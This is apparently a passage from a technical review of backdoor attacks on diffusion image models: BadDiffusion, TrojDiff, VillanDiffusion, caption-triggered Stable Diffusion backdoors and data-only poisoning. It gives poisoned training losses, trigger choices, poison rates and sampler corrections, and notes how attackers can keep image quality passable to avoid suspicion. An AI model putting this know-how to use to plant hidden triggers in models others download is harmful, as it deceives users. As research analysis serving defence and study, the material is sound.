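| Epochs | FID at 20% | MSE at 20% | FID at 50% | MSE at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.10 | 0.0842 | 18.93 | 0.00073 |
| 20 | 16.11 | 0.0071 | 21.74 | 0.00004 |
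| 30 | 15.09 | 0.0006 | 15.45 | 0.00001 |
| 50 | 9.14 | 0.00001 | 10.82 | 0.000004 |

The paper says ten epochs at a 20% poison rate are enough for the hat. But the structural similarity was 0.61, so by the same rough estimate about four runs in ten still missed the target. At 50%, ten epochs were enough. At both rates, the FID after ten epochs was worse than the clean model's 14.83 and fell below it only with further training. An attacker who wants the model to pass a quality check would therefore need to keep training after the backdoor works.

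Results near the threshold also vary between experiments. For the hat with the grey box at 5% and 50 epochs, the MSE is 0.158 in one appendix table and 0.0735 in another. This difference is too large to treat 5% as a reliable cut-off in either direction.

### The choice of trigger

High poison rates damage ordinary images much more with the grey box than with the stop sign. At a 90% poison rate, the FID with the stop sign stayed below 8 for all five targets, even though only 5,000 of the 50,000 images were clean. With the grey box, it ranged from 12.25 to 55.42. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers make training collapse more easily.

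The choice of target also affects FID. With the grey box as the trigger at 90%, the box in the corner gave the worst FID and the shoe gave the best. Chou and colleagues read this as a sign that colourful or complex targets protect the model from overfitting to the backdoor. With the stop sign as the trigger, however, even the box in the corner had an FID of 7.98, so a plain target seems to do serious harm only when the trigger is also plain. The experiments compare just two triggers, which differ in colour and shape as well as complexity, so they cannot isolate the cause.

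Another test varied the trigger's size, apparently at a poison rate of 5%, since its results for 14 × 14 pixels nearly match those in the main experiment at that rate. For the grey box and the hat, the MSE rose from 0.013 at 18 × 18 pixels to 0.160 at 14 × 14 and 0.233 at 4 × 4. The smallest box had hardly any effect, since the clean model's MSE was 0.241. This fits the gap between training and activation described above. An 18 × 18 box covers about a third of the image, but a 4 × 4 box covers less than 2% and leaves nearly all of the input looking like ordinary noise.

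The stop sign does not follow the same pattern. Chou and colleagues describe its MSE as stable at every size, which is roughly true for the hat target, where it ranged from 0.082 to 0.166. But those values are all high, so the attack is stable only in the sense that it partly works at every size. With the shoe as the target, the 8 × 8 pixel sign gave the best result (0.043), while the 14 × 14 sign did much worse (0.168). Size alone does not determine whether a trigger works, and some of this may be the same variation between runs that appears elsewhere at 5%.

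### Larger images and picture repair

To check that the attack works on larger images, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model for 100 epochs. The model generates 256 × 256 pixel faces in the style of CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a picture of a cat. The clean model had an FID of 8.43 and an MSE of 0.385. At a poison rate of 20%, the FID was 7.43 and the MSE was 0.0033. At 50%, they were 7.51 and 0.00002.

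The BadDiffusion paper describes a 20% poisoning rate as enough for this model. The attack worked less well at that rate on a second pair, in which a grey box should produce a hat. The MSE was still 0.066 at 20%, about a quarter of the clean model's 0.252, and fell to 0.001 only at 30%. Each figure comes from a single run.

The backdoor also works when the model is used to repair damaged images. In this attack scenario, the user supplies an image that contains the trigger. Chou and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model with the stop sign as the trigger and the box in the corner as the target, at a poison rate of 10%. They damaged 2,048 images by adding noise or by cutting out lines or boxes. The model repaired the images without the trigger and produced the target when the trigger was present. These inputs contain a photograph behind the trigger, so they are closer to the stamped training images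 than samples from N(g, I) are.

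## TrojDiff: changing the noise distribution and the sampler

BadDiffusion alters the training label so that the backdoor works with the victim's ordinary sampler. TrojDiff (Chen et al., CVPR 2023) keeps the ordinary label but needs a special sampler whenever the noise contains the trigger. It also allows a wider choice of target, since the triggered model can produce varied pictures of a whole class as well as one fixed image.

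### The triggered noise and the poisoned process

Let δ be the trigger, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise remains. The triggered noise is

x_T = μ + γε, where μ = (1−γ)δ and ε ~ N(0, I)

so it follows the distribution N(μ, γ²I), and its values stay fairly small. The poisoned forward process takes a target image x_0 to this noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)(γε + μ)

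TrojDiff changes the ordinary closed form only by replacing ε with γε + μ, so the trigger and the noise keep the same proportions at every step. The trigger also appears earlier than in BadDiffusion, where its weight is 1 − √ᾱ_t. At step 100 of the standard schedule, that weight is about 0.05, while TrojDiff multiplies μ by 0.32.

A single step of the process has mean √α_t x_{t−1} + k_t μ and variance (1−α_t)γ², where k_t sets how much of the trigger the step adds. Later steps shrink these additions along with the image, so the closed form holds only if

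k_t + √α_t k_{t−1} + √(α_t α_{t−1}) k_{t−2} + … = √(1−ᾱ_t)

Chen and colleagues solve this numerically, starting from t = 1, and write that they could not find an analytic solution. There is a short one, however. Everything after the first term equals √α_t times the same sum for the previous step, so

k_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) − √α_t √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})

On the standard schedule, k_t starts at 0.01, falls to about 0.003 and climbs back to 0.01 by the last step.

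TrojDiff needs a special sampler, and for an attacker this difference from BadDiffusion matters more than the trigger schedule. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) calls the schedule the key distinction between the two attacks. (The paper's formula for a TrojDiff step has γ in the noise variance where the closed form needs γ².)

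### An unchanged label and a special sampler

The example pixel shows how this works. It is white in the target, √ᾱ_t is 0.5, and the draw of noise is ε = 0.2. With γ = 0.6 and δ = −0.5, μ is −0.2 and γε + μ is −0.08. Then

x_t = 0.5 × 1 + 0.866 × (−0.08) = 0.431

The label is still ε = 0.2, and the loss for poisoned examples is

‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)(γε + μ), t)‖²

If this white pixel came from an ordinary training example, a value of 0.431 would mean that its noise was −0.08, which would also be the correct output. The network can get both cases right only by detecting the trigger in the image as a whole.

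In *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) interpret TrojDiff in these terms and test the general idea without a trigger. They trained networks on noise from simple number generators whose output contains regularities, and replaced the training images with random values so that only the noise contained patterns to learn. The prediction error could fall below the lowest possible with truly random noise when the test noise came from the same generator, but it rose above that limit on ordinary noise. Shuffling the generator's values removed most of the advantage, so the networks had learned from the order of the values. Some models trained on real images with such noise also generated better pictures when the initial noise came from the same generator.

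Because the label ignores μ and γ, the sampler has to account for them. An ordinary sampler would take the output of 0.2 at face value and estimate the clean pixel as (0.431 − 0.866 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.515, a light grey. TrojDiff's sampler instead computes

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)(γ ε_θ(x_t, t) + μ))/√ᾱ_t

which gives the correct value of 1. Its full ancestral update, after some rearranging, is

x_{t−1} = √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) μ + (1/√α_t)(x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) μ − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · γ ε_θ(x_t, t)) + γσ_t z

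At each step, the sampler subtracts the trigger at its current strength and takes an ordinary step, but with both the predicted noise and the fresh noise scaled by γ. It then adds the trigger back at the strength for the next noise level. The paper's equation 12 places one of the μ terms inside the predicted clean image, but according to the derivation in equation 8, the term belongs in the mean of x_{t−1}, where this description puts it.

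The deterministic version, for DDIM with η = 0, is simpler:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})(γ ε_θ(x_t, t) + μ)

If the example pixel jumps to the level where √ᾱ = 0.6 and √(1−ᾱ) = 0.8, its value becomes 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.536, the same as in the poisoned process at that level. Ordinary DDIM would give 0.469. The DDPM and DDIM derivations lead to the same training loss, so the attacker can train one network and use it with either sampler.

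### Three kinds of target

A TrojDiff target can be a class in the training data (the In-D2D attack), a class from outside it (Out-D2D) or a single image (D2I). Chen and colleagues used horses as the In-D2D target for CIFAR-10. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used at 64 × 64 pixels, they sorted the faces into eight classes by whether they showed makeup, an open mouth and a smile, and targeted the class with all three. The Out-D2D target was the handwritten digit 8 from the MNIST dataset, and the D2I target was a picture of Mickey Mouse.

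When the target is a class in the training data, such as horses in CIFAR-10, the attacker needs no extra images. The training program uses each horse in a batch twice, with the same timestep and the same draw of ε. One copy gets ordinary noise and the other gets triggered noise, and the label is ε for both. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images are horses, so about one training example in eleven is poisoned. For the other two kinds of target, the program draws extra target images at each training step and combines them only with triggered noise.

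The trigger can also take two forms. A blended trigger is a picture that covers the whole input, and Chen and colleagues used Hello Kitty with γ = 0.6. A patch trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner, and γ becomes a mask with a separate value for each pixel. The mask is 1 outside the square, which leaves the noise unchanged, and 0.1 inside it, where the input becomes 0.9 + 0.1ε.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA

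Chen and colleagues fine-tuned public models for 100,000 steps. They generated 10,000 images from triggered noise to measure the attack and 50,000 from ordinary noise to measure FID. The table averages the results for the blended and patch triggers. The FID range covers the three kinds of target. The clean FID comes from a model fine-tuned the same way but without a backdoor.

| Sampler and data | ASR, inside class | ASR, outside class | MSE, one image | FID | Clean FID |
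|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 84.70% | 99.55% | 0.00001 | 4.61–4.80 | 4.60 |
| DDPM, CelebA | 94.65% | 99.45% | 0.00014 | 5.55–5.80 | 5.88 |
| DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 84.40% | 98.15% | 0.00004 | 4.37–4.82 | 4.25 |
| DDIM, CelebA | 93.20% | 98.85% | 0.00035 | 6.08–6.40 | 6.29 |

The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* puts TrojDiff's success rate at more than 99%, but with DDPM that is true only when the target is the outside class. When the target was horses, the success rate was 90.1% with the blended trigger and 79.3% with the patch trigger. Some of the misses are errors by the image classifier used to measure success, which recognised only 90.0% of real horses from the test set.

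On CelebA, the classifier assigned 94.65% of the triggered outputs to the target class, compared with 89.6% of real test photographs from that class. Chen and colleagues conclude that the outputs are closer to the training images than the test photographs are. Another possible explanation is that the outputs are less varied than real photographs, with more typical faces that are easier to classify. Chen and colleagues measured variety only for images generated from ordinary noise. Their other measure for class targets, attack precision, is the share of outputs that fall within the range of real target images, and like the success rate, it could stay high even if the model kept producing a few similar faces.

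The backdoor did little harm to ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the average FID was at most 0.20 higher than the clean fine-tuned model's with DDPM, and at most 0.57 higher with DDIM. This comparison separates the effect of the backdoor from the effect of fine-tuning, which the BadDiffusion paper's inconsistent baseline does not allow. But a user who compared the downloaded DDPM with the public original would see a higher FID, 4.61 to 4.80 against 3.18. That might make a careful user suspicious, but it would not prove that the model has a backdoor, because clean fine-tuning causes nearly all of the difference.

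### Training time and the strength of the trigger

The backdoor takes tens of thousands of training steps to form. Chen and colleagues tracked its success rate on CIFAR-10 with horses as the target class, using DDIM and the blended trigger. The rate was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000. It then rose slightly and levelled off at around 100,000 steps. The quality of ordinary images stayed stable throughout. A clean CIFAR-10 model should generate a horse about one time in ten, so a rate of 0% suggests that the triggered outputs were not ordinary pictures at that stage. This may be because the network had not yet learned to output ε for triggered inputs, and so gave the special sampler the wrong values at every step.

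For the blended trigger, the success rate was highest at γ = 0.6. At γ = 0.3, the input was mostly trigger, and parts of the trigger remained in the generated pictures. At γ = 0.9, the success rate fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the overlap between the two noise distributions, which makes them hard for the model to distinguish.

The distributions overlap at any single pixel but hardly at all across a whole image. At γ = 0.9, the expected sum of squares for a CIFAR-10 input is at most about 2,520, which is about seven standard deviations below the expected value for ordinary noise. The initial noise therefore contains enough information to identify the trigger almost every time, and the network may not have learned such a faint signal well.

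The patch trigger also needs some noise. A completely white patch, with γ = 0 inside it, left an abnormal grey square in the corner of the generated images. For the digit 8 on CIFAR-10 with DDPM, attack precision fell from 75.3% to 40.1%, and for the Mickey Mouse picture the MSE rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024. Chen and colleagues say this is because a model cannot turn pixels with a fixed value into varied outputs, but that doesn't explain why the attack also got worse when the target was a single image, which requires no variety.

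The sampler's own formula points to a simpler cause. It multiplies the network's output by γ, so at γ = 0 the network has no influence inside the patch. Both x_T and μ are 1 there, and the predicted clean pixel is

x̂_0 = (1 − √(1−ᾱ_T))/√ᾱ_T = 0.003

This is mid-grey on the scale from −1 to 1, and the value stays the same at every later step. If the patch is 3 pixels wide and the target is black or white there, a grey square would produce an MSE of 0.0022 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which fits the size of the error. For horses on CIFAR-10, attack precision hardly changed, perhaps because a small grey corner looks less out of place in a photograph than on the black background of an MNIST digit. Setting γ to 0.1 lets the network replace the patch with part of the target.

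### Control over the sampler

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training and designs the special sampler. In their scenario, however, the user receives only the trained weights and generates images with the ordinary sampler. Given triggered noise, that sampler would make the error shown above for the example pixel. The experiments do not test what it would produce. To activate the backdoor as tested, the attacker must either run the model or replace the user's sampling code.

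An, Chou and colleagues (2023) object in *Elijah*, a later defence against diffusion backdoors, that someone has to switch manually to a separate reverse process to trigger TrojDiff. The special sampler cannot run all the time, because on ordinary noise it would subtract a trigger that is not there. It also needs μ at every step, so anyone who inspects the modified code could find the trigger. An attacker who can rewrite the sampling code could also make it return the target image directly, without altering the model.

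The attacker must also supply the initial noise, which *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) considers impossible on a victim's machine. The same objection applies to BadDiffusion, but only TrojDiff needs a special sampler. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues criticise TrojDiff for assuming access to the sampler, and they aim to make a backdoor work with DDIM and other standard samplers, unmodified.

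## VillanDiffusion: why the sampler decides whether the backdoor works

BadDiffusion assumes that the victim uses ancestral sampling, but many users prefer faster, deterministic samplers such as DDIM. VillanDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues, extends the attack to these samplers and to more kinds of model, including some that are triggered by captions. The change for deterministic samplers is small. The network has to add twice as much of the stamped image to its output. The backdoor in a model trained this way fails with ancestral sampling.

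### One formula for several kinds of model

In general form, the clean forward process is x_t = α̂(t) x_0 + β̂(t) ε, where α̂ sets how much of the image remains and β̂ sets how much noise there is. For DDPM, these are √ᾱ_t and √(1−ᾱ_t). The poisoned process in VillanDiffusion has a third schedule, ρ̂:

x'_t = α̂(t) y + ρ̂(t) r + β̂(t) ε

As in BadDiffusion, y is the target and r is a training image with the trigger stamped on it. The poisoned process has to start at the target and end centred on r, with as much noise as the clean process has at its end. Setting ρ̂(t) = 1 − √ᾱ_t gives BadDiffusion. VillanDiffusion uses the same β̂ for clean and poisoned examples, so the formula does not cover TrojDiff, which also weakens the noise.

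Because the formula doesn't fix the schedules, it also covers score-based models such as NCSN, which keep α̂ constant and add more and more noise to the image. A latent diffusion model compresses the image with an encoder, runs the diffusion process on the smaller array, and turns the result back into pixels with a decoder. The poisoned process has the same form there, but acts on the compressed arrays.

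To derive the training label, Chou and colleagues need the coefficients of a single step:

x'_t = k_t x'_{t−1} + h_t r + w_t ε_t

They compute these numerically, starting from t = 1. The first is k_t = α̂(t)/α̂(t−1). For the other two, they take the total amount of r or noise required at step t and subtract what the earlier steps have already contributed. Their formulas contain long sums, but these collapse in the same way as TrojDiff's:

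h_t = ρ̂(t) − k_t ρ̂(t−1)

w_t² = β̂(t)² − k_t² β̂(t−1)²

With BadDiffusion's schedule, h_t is 1 − √α_t, the same as in the original attack.

### Why a deterministic sampler needs twice the correction

The factor of two follows from the SDE and the ODE for sampling. Let β(t) be the continuous version of β_t. In a DDPM, f(x, t) is −½β(t)x, g(t)² is β(t), and the score is −ε/√(1−ᾱ_t). The victim's software puts the network's output in place of ε and therefore computes

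SDE: dx = [−½β(t) x + β(t) · output/√(1−ᾱ_t)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

ODE: dx = [−½β(t) x + ½β(t) · output/√(1−ᾱ_t)] dt

The poisoned process is an ordinary one measured from r, so the first term in the brackets ought to be −½β(t)(x − r). The software leaves out +½β(t) r. This missing term is the same in both equations, because it comes from the shrinking in the forward process and has nothing to do with the score. The network can supply it by outputting ε + m r for some multiple m, but the ODE gives the output only half as much weight. Matching the missing term gives

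SDE: m = ½√(1−ᾱ_t)

ODE: m = √(1−ᾱ_t)

The first matches BadDiffusion's correction except for a small difference due to its finite steps. For the example pixel, where r = −0.5 and ε = 0.2, the label is about −0.017 for the stochastic sampler and −0.233 for the deterministic one.

A single DDIM jump from √ᾱ = 0.5 to √ᾱ = 0.6 shows the effect. The pixel starts at 0.423, and the poisoned process with the same noise would put it at 0.560 after the jump. With the uncorrected label of 0.2, DDIM moves it to 0.460. BadDiffusion's label gives 0.512, which closes about half of the gap, and the doubled correction gives 0.564. The remaining error of 0.004 comes from the size of the jump.

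The missing half adds up over a whole run. If a network predicts ε perfectly and adds BadDiffusion's correction, but the user runs a deterministic sampler, the sample is about 1.9 r away from the intended path by the time √ᾱ_t reaches 0.5. For this pixel, that is nearly −1. With ancestral sampling, the sample would deviate by only about 0.8 r even if the network added no correction. The deterministic sampler gives the noise estimate less weight, so it pulls a stray sample back less strongly.

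The network receives x_t and t, but no information about which sampler is running. One label therefore cannot suit both kinds of sampler, and the attacker has to choose between them before releasing the model.

### The loss with a randomness parameter

Chou and colleagues put this choice into the loss as a parameter ζ, which is 0 for deterministic samplers and 1 for stochastic ones. The loss for a poisoned example is

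‖ε − [2H(t)/((1+ζ)G(t)²)] r − ε_θ(x'_t, t)‖²

H and G depend on the one-step coefficients. Their definitions in the paper are long, but working them through gives H(t) = −h_t/k_t and G(t)² = w_t²/(k_t β̂(t)). The label is therefore ε + m r, with

m = [2/(1+ζ)] · h_t β̂(t)/w_t²

For BadDiffusion's schedule and ζ = 1, m is √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t), the same multiple as in the original attack. Setting ζ = 0 doubles it. Clean examples keep the ordinary noise-prediction loss. Two weights on each training example determine whether it counts towards the clean task, the backdoor task or both.

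VillanDiffusion contains two misprints that could cause errors in a reimplementation of the attack. In the main text, the formula for c(t), which goes into H, has β̂(t−1) where the appendix derivation has its square. The definition of r next to the loss also swaps the trigger and the photograph.

The choice of ζ also matters to defenders because it changes how much of the trigger appears in the network's output. Truong and Le (2025) calculate this amount for VillanDiffusion by matching it to the ancestral update, which gives the value for ζ = 1. A model trained for deterministic samplers learns to add twice as much.

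### Turning the randomness up and down

DDIM's parameter η changes the amount of fresh noise without changing the network, so it allows a direct test. When the steps are small, ζ corresponds to η², so the correct multiple of r is √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+η²). Chou and colleagues ran BadDiffusion models and VillanDiffusion models trained with ζ = 0 at six values of η. The table shows the MSE for the stop sign trigger and the hat target on CIFAR-10, where a clean model scores about 0.24. The second column shows the correct multiple of r in units of √(1−ᾱ_t). In these units, BadDiffusion supplies about 0.5 and VillanDiffusion about 1 at every η.

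| η | Correct multiple | BadDiffusion, 20% poison rate | VillanDiffusion, 20% | BadDiffusion, 50% | VillanDiffusion, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.236 | 0.00004 | 0.235 | 0.000002 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.236 | 0.000004 | 0.235 | 0.000002 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.237 | 0.0026 | 0.237 | 0.0005 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.239 | 0.087 | 0.239 | 0.055 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.240 | 0.179 | 0.240 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.146 | 0.0008 | 0.148 |

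BadDiffusion works only at η = 1, and VillanDiffusion works at low η but not at high η, which agrees with the theory. The main text of the paper describes BadDiffusion's results as bad at η = 1 and good at η = 0, but this is evidently a slip that swaps the two values. The appendix describes BadDiffusion as effective only with stochastic samplers, and the numbers there confirm it.

The theory explains VillanDiffusion's results better than BadDiffusion's. VillanDiffusion gets steadily worse between η = 0.2 and η = 0.8, as the correct multiple moves away from the one it supplies. BadDiffusion already fails completely at η = 0.8, where the correct multiple is 0.61 and its own is 0.5, although VillanDiffusion tolerates a larger mismatch at η = 0.4. Even at η = 1 and a 20% poison rate, BadDiffusion's error is 0.019, far above the 0.0003 it had with the original ancestral sampler. DDIM may have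 skipped steps in this test, which would also change the correct multiple, but the paper does not give the number of steps.

The results follow the same pattern for a second target, the stop sign itself in its original position. At η = 0 and a 20% poison rate, BadDiffusion's error for this target was 0.128, slightly below the clean model's 0.148. This may be because part of the trigger survives in the output when the correction is too small, and here the trigger is also the target.

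With three other deterministic samplers, UniPC, DPM-Solver and PNDM, BadDiffusion's error for the hat was 0.234 to 0.236, compared with at most 0.0001 for VillanDiffusion. BadDiffusion fails because the label its network learned is wrong for these samplers, not because it had too few poisoned examples. Raising the poison rate from 20% to 50% made almost no difference.

A VillanDiffusion model trained for DDIM at η = 0 largely stops producing the target when the user sets η to 0.8 or 1. *Backdoor Sentinel* credits VillanDiffusion with showing that backdoors "remain stable across different samplers". That is true of the method, since an attacker can set ζ for either kind of sampler, but not of a single trained model.

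### Results on CIFAR-10

For the main experiments, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the same Google model as in the BadDiffusion paper, but for 100 epochs. They generated 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 triggered images with each of seven samplers in nine configurations: DDIM, DEIS, Heun, PNDM, UniPC, and two versions each of DPM-Solver and DPM-Solver++. The table shows results for the stop sign and the hat with three of the samplers.

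| Poison rate | FID, UniPC | FID, DDIM | FID, PNDM | MSE, UniPC | MSE, DDIM | MSE, PNDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.15 | 16.39 | 12.14 | 0.241 | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.94 | 10.63 | 7.07 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 8.95 | 10.77 | 7.02 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 8.97 | 10.76 | 7.15 | 0.00013 | 0.00003 | 0.00006 |
| 50% | 9.51 | 11.33 | 7.63 | 0.00007 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 |
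| 90% | 12.08 | 15.13 | 10.36 | 0.00009 | 0.000002 | 0.00003 |

These three samplers represent all nine configurations because each of the other six almost always has the same results as one of them. At a 10% poison rate, UniPC, DEIS and all four DPM configurations have an FID of 8.95 and an MSE of 0.0123. Heun's results also match PNDM's. Different algorithms should not agree to the last digit at nearly every poison rate, so some of the configurations probably ran the same code under different names. The results are good evidence that the attack works with three deterministic samplers, but weaker evidence that it works with the other six configurations.

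VillanDiffusion concludes that a poison rate of about 10% is enough, but this is optimistic, as was BadDiffusion's 5%. With DDIM at 10%, the error across the ten combinations of trigger and target ranged from under 1% to 30% of the clean model's. The worst case used the grey box as the trigger and a shifted copy of it as the target, with a structural similarity of 0.58. At 20%, the error was at most about 1% of the clean model's for every combination, so 20% is a safer estimate of the rate the attack needs.

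Ordinary images remained good at these rates. As in the BadDiffusion experiments, the poisoned models often had a better FID than the clean one, and the grey box harmed image quality more than the stop sign at high poison rates. When the target was the trigger's own pattern and the poison rate was 90%, DDIM's FID was 35.84 with the grey box and 14.43 with the stop sign. Clipping intermediate values, which weakens BadDiffusion, left most of these backdoors working.

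VillanDiffusion also works when the model repairs damaged pictures. Chou and colleagues tested models with a 20% poison rate and a stop-sign trigger. They damaged 1,024 images by adding noise or removing lines or boxes, then repaired them with four samplers, using 50 steps for each. For the hat target, the MSE was at most 0.003 after noise or missing lines, but about 0.022 after missing boxes. For the shoe target, it rose to between 0.032 and 0.034 after missing boxes. The backdoored models repaired trigger-free images slightly better than the clean model did, as measured by LPIPS, which scores how different two images look.

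### Larger, latent and score-based models

The attack reduces image quality more on 256 × 256 pixel faces. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a CelebA-HQ model for 1,500 epochs and reported a successful backdoor at a 20% poison rate, with FID about 25% to 85% higher than the clean model's. They expect longer training to narrow this gap, but did not test it. BadDiffusion's FID on the same kind of faces was better than the clean model's at this poison rate, so a user who checks image quality has more reason to suspect VillanDiffusion than BadDiffusion.

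The appendix also records some outright failures on these faces. With the stop sign, the hat and a 20% poison rate, UniPC had an MSE of 0.244, close to the clean model's 0.252, while five other configurations scored 0.0012. The third-order version of DPM-Solver failed in several other runs. These samplers match the others exactly in most of the remaining results, so a faulty or unfinished run seems more likely than a real weakness of the attack. Each result comes from one run, so it is hard to be sure.

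Latent diffusion models needed much higher poison rates. After 2,000 epochs of fine-tuning on CelebA-HQ, the backdoor with a stop sign trigger and a hat target had no measurable effect at a 50% poison rate but worked at 70%. The backdoor with an eyeglasses trigger and a cat target still failed at 70%, with an MSE of 0.372 compared with the clean model's 0.384. It worked only at 90%, where the MSE with UniPC was 0.0003. An attacker who trains the model can choose any poison rate, so needing 90% is an obstacle only if that much poison makes ordinary images noticeably worse. Chou and colleagues report that FID for the cat backdoor rose by at most 7.2%. The four samplers gave different results in this experiment, which makes it better evidence than the CIFAR-10 tables that the attack works across deterministic samplers.

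The results on score-based models are weaker. Chou and colleagues trained an NCSN model on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs and then fine-tuned it with the stop sign and the hat for 46,875 steps. They also added training examples in which the bare trigger replaced the stamped photograph. This addresses BadDiffusion's mismatch between training and activation. They reported a success rate of 70% and an FID 12.7% above the clean model's when the number of added examples was 70% of the dataset's size.

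That success rate counts every output whose MSE falls below a threshold, and it seems high given the average MSE of about 0.107 and structural similarity of about 0.45 in these runs. If every output either matched the hat or had an MSE of 0.24, the value for a clean DDPM, these averages would correspond to a success rate of roughly 45% to 55%. Adding ten times as many bare-trigger examples reduced the MSE only to about 0.10 and raised the FID above 17.

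One possible reason is that the trigger is faint relative to the noise. A score-based model does not scale down the image's pixel values, so its noise has to grow much larger than those values to hide the image. The poisoned process still ends centred on r at ordinary brightness, so the network may often be unable to tell whether the trigger is there.

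## When a caption or another condition supplies the missing pair

A text-to-image model learns from captions stored next to their images, so an attacker can put the trigger in the caption and leave the noising process alone. VillanDiffusion includes an attack of this kind. For poisoned examples, it keeps the ordinary conditional loss, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², where c is the caption's embedding (the array of numbers that a text encoder produces from the words), and replaces both the image and the caption:

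‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t y + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε, t, c′)‖²

Here y is the target and c′ is the embedding of the same caption with the trigger added at the end. The label is the true noise ε, without any multiple of a stamped image added, and the randomness parameter ζ no longer appears. Given c′, the network learns the ordinary score for a dataset in which every image is the target. Stochastic and deterministic samplers can both use that score, so the attacker no longer has to guess which one the victim will run.

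Chou and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 1 for every training example. Each caption therefore appeared once unchanged, paired with its own image, and once with the trigger added, paired with the target. An attacker could get the same average loss, apart from a constant factor, by adding one poisoned pair to the dataset for every clean pair, without changing the training program. The attack is therefore equivalent to data poisoning at a rate of 50%, although they present it as a new loss.

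### Which words work as triggers

Chou and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1-4, a public text-to-image model. They froze the text encoder and fine-tuned the model for 50,000 steps with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They used two datasets, one of 833 captioned pictures of Pokémon and one of celebrity faces with written descriptions. The two targets were a picture of a cat and a picture of a hacker, and the ten triggers included ordinary words, made-up words and emoji.

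The table shows how many outputs had an MSE from the target below a fixed threshold. In each cell, the first figure is for captions with the trigger and the second is for captions without it.

| Trigger | Faces, cat | Faces, hacker | Pokémon, cat | Pokémon, hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mignneko" | 99.8% / 7.0% | 100% / 1.0% | 99.6% / 13.3% | 100% / 15.7% |
| "latte coffee" | 63.5% / 4.1% | 100% / 1.8% | 99.2% / 11.2% | 100% / 4.4% |
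| "sks" | 99.5% / 5.5% | 100% / 0.5% | 28.1% / 16.5% | 88.8% / 75.5% |
| "anonymous" | 4.1% / 6.0% | 80.9% / 2.0% | 22.9% / 17.7% | 88.4% / 77.9% |
| four dots | 4.4% / 4.4% | 21.0% / 11.4% | 23.7% / 24.1% | 80.3% / 74.7% |

The made-up word "mignneko" worked in all four settings, while the row of dots worked in none. Chou and colleagues attribute this to how far each trigger moves the caption's embedding, which they measure by the cosine similarity between the embeddings with and without the trigger. Because the text encoder is frozen, a trigger that barely changes the embedding gives the denoiser almost the same input for both tasks, even though the training images differ. The same ambiguity arises when someone adds copies of a target to an unconditional dataset. With equal weights on the two tasks, an accurate model would produce the target about half the time for either caption.

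In practice, the failed backdoors were further from one half. With the dots as the trigger, the model trained on faces almost never produced the cat, while the Pokémon model produced the hacker in about three quarters of its outputs even without the trigger. Leakage of this kind also ruins ordinary images. For the hacker target on Pokémon, the FID was between 155 and 184 with the four triggers that leaked most and 57 with "latte coffee". (Some of the smaller percentages may be ordinary pictures that happen to fall under the threshold.)

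Similarity is only part of the explanation. On the face dataset, the trigger "anonymous" produced the hacker in 80.9% of outputs and the cat in 4.1%, even though the captions and the encoder, and therefore the embeddings, were the same. Chou and colleagues say this trigger performs well on faces, but that is true only for the hacker.

### Poisoning only the data

The attacker in those tests still runs the training. In the garbage-truck test by Pan and colleagues, the attacker could edit only the dataset. The attacker stamped pictures from other classes and gave them the caption of the target class, garbage trucks. The real garbage-truck pictures had no stamp.

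They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's denoiser on two small datasets, ImageNette (10 classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes), and trained a class-conditional DDPM on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The stamp was either a small black-and-white square or a faint Hello Kitty pattern, and the poison rates ranged from 1% to 20%.

When asked for the target class, the models produced some stamped pictures of the wrong object and some of the right object, such as a garbage truck with a square in the corner. No training image showed the right object with a stamp. The table compares these outputs with the share of training images with the target's caption that were stamped. That share is calculated from a formula in the paper, assuming the classes are equally large.

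| Dataset | Poison rate | Stamped share in training | Wrong object, stamped | Right object, stamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

A model that exactly reproduced its training data would generate stamped pictures of the wrong object at the rates in the third column and would never stamp the right object. The measured wrong-object rates are 3 to 12 percentage points above those rates, so most of this effect is ordinary learning from mislabelled pairs. The stamped garbage trucks are more surprising and suggest that the network learned the stamp partly as a property of the caption, separately from the object in the picture.

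Guidance, a common sampling technique, may contribute to this. It exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with the requested caption from images in general, and the stamp appears only with that caption. Pan and colleagues found more stamps when they increased the guidance weight.

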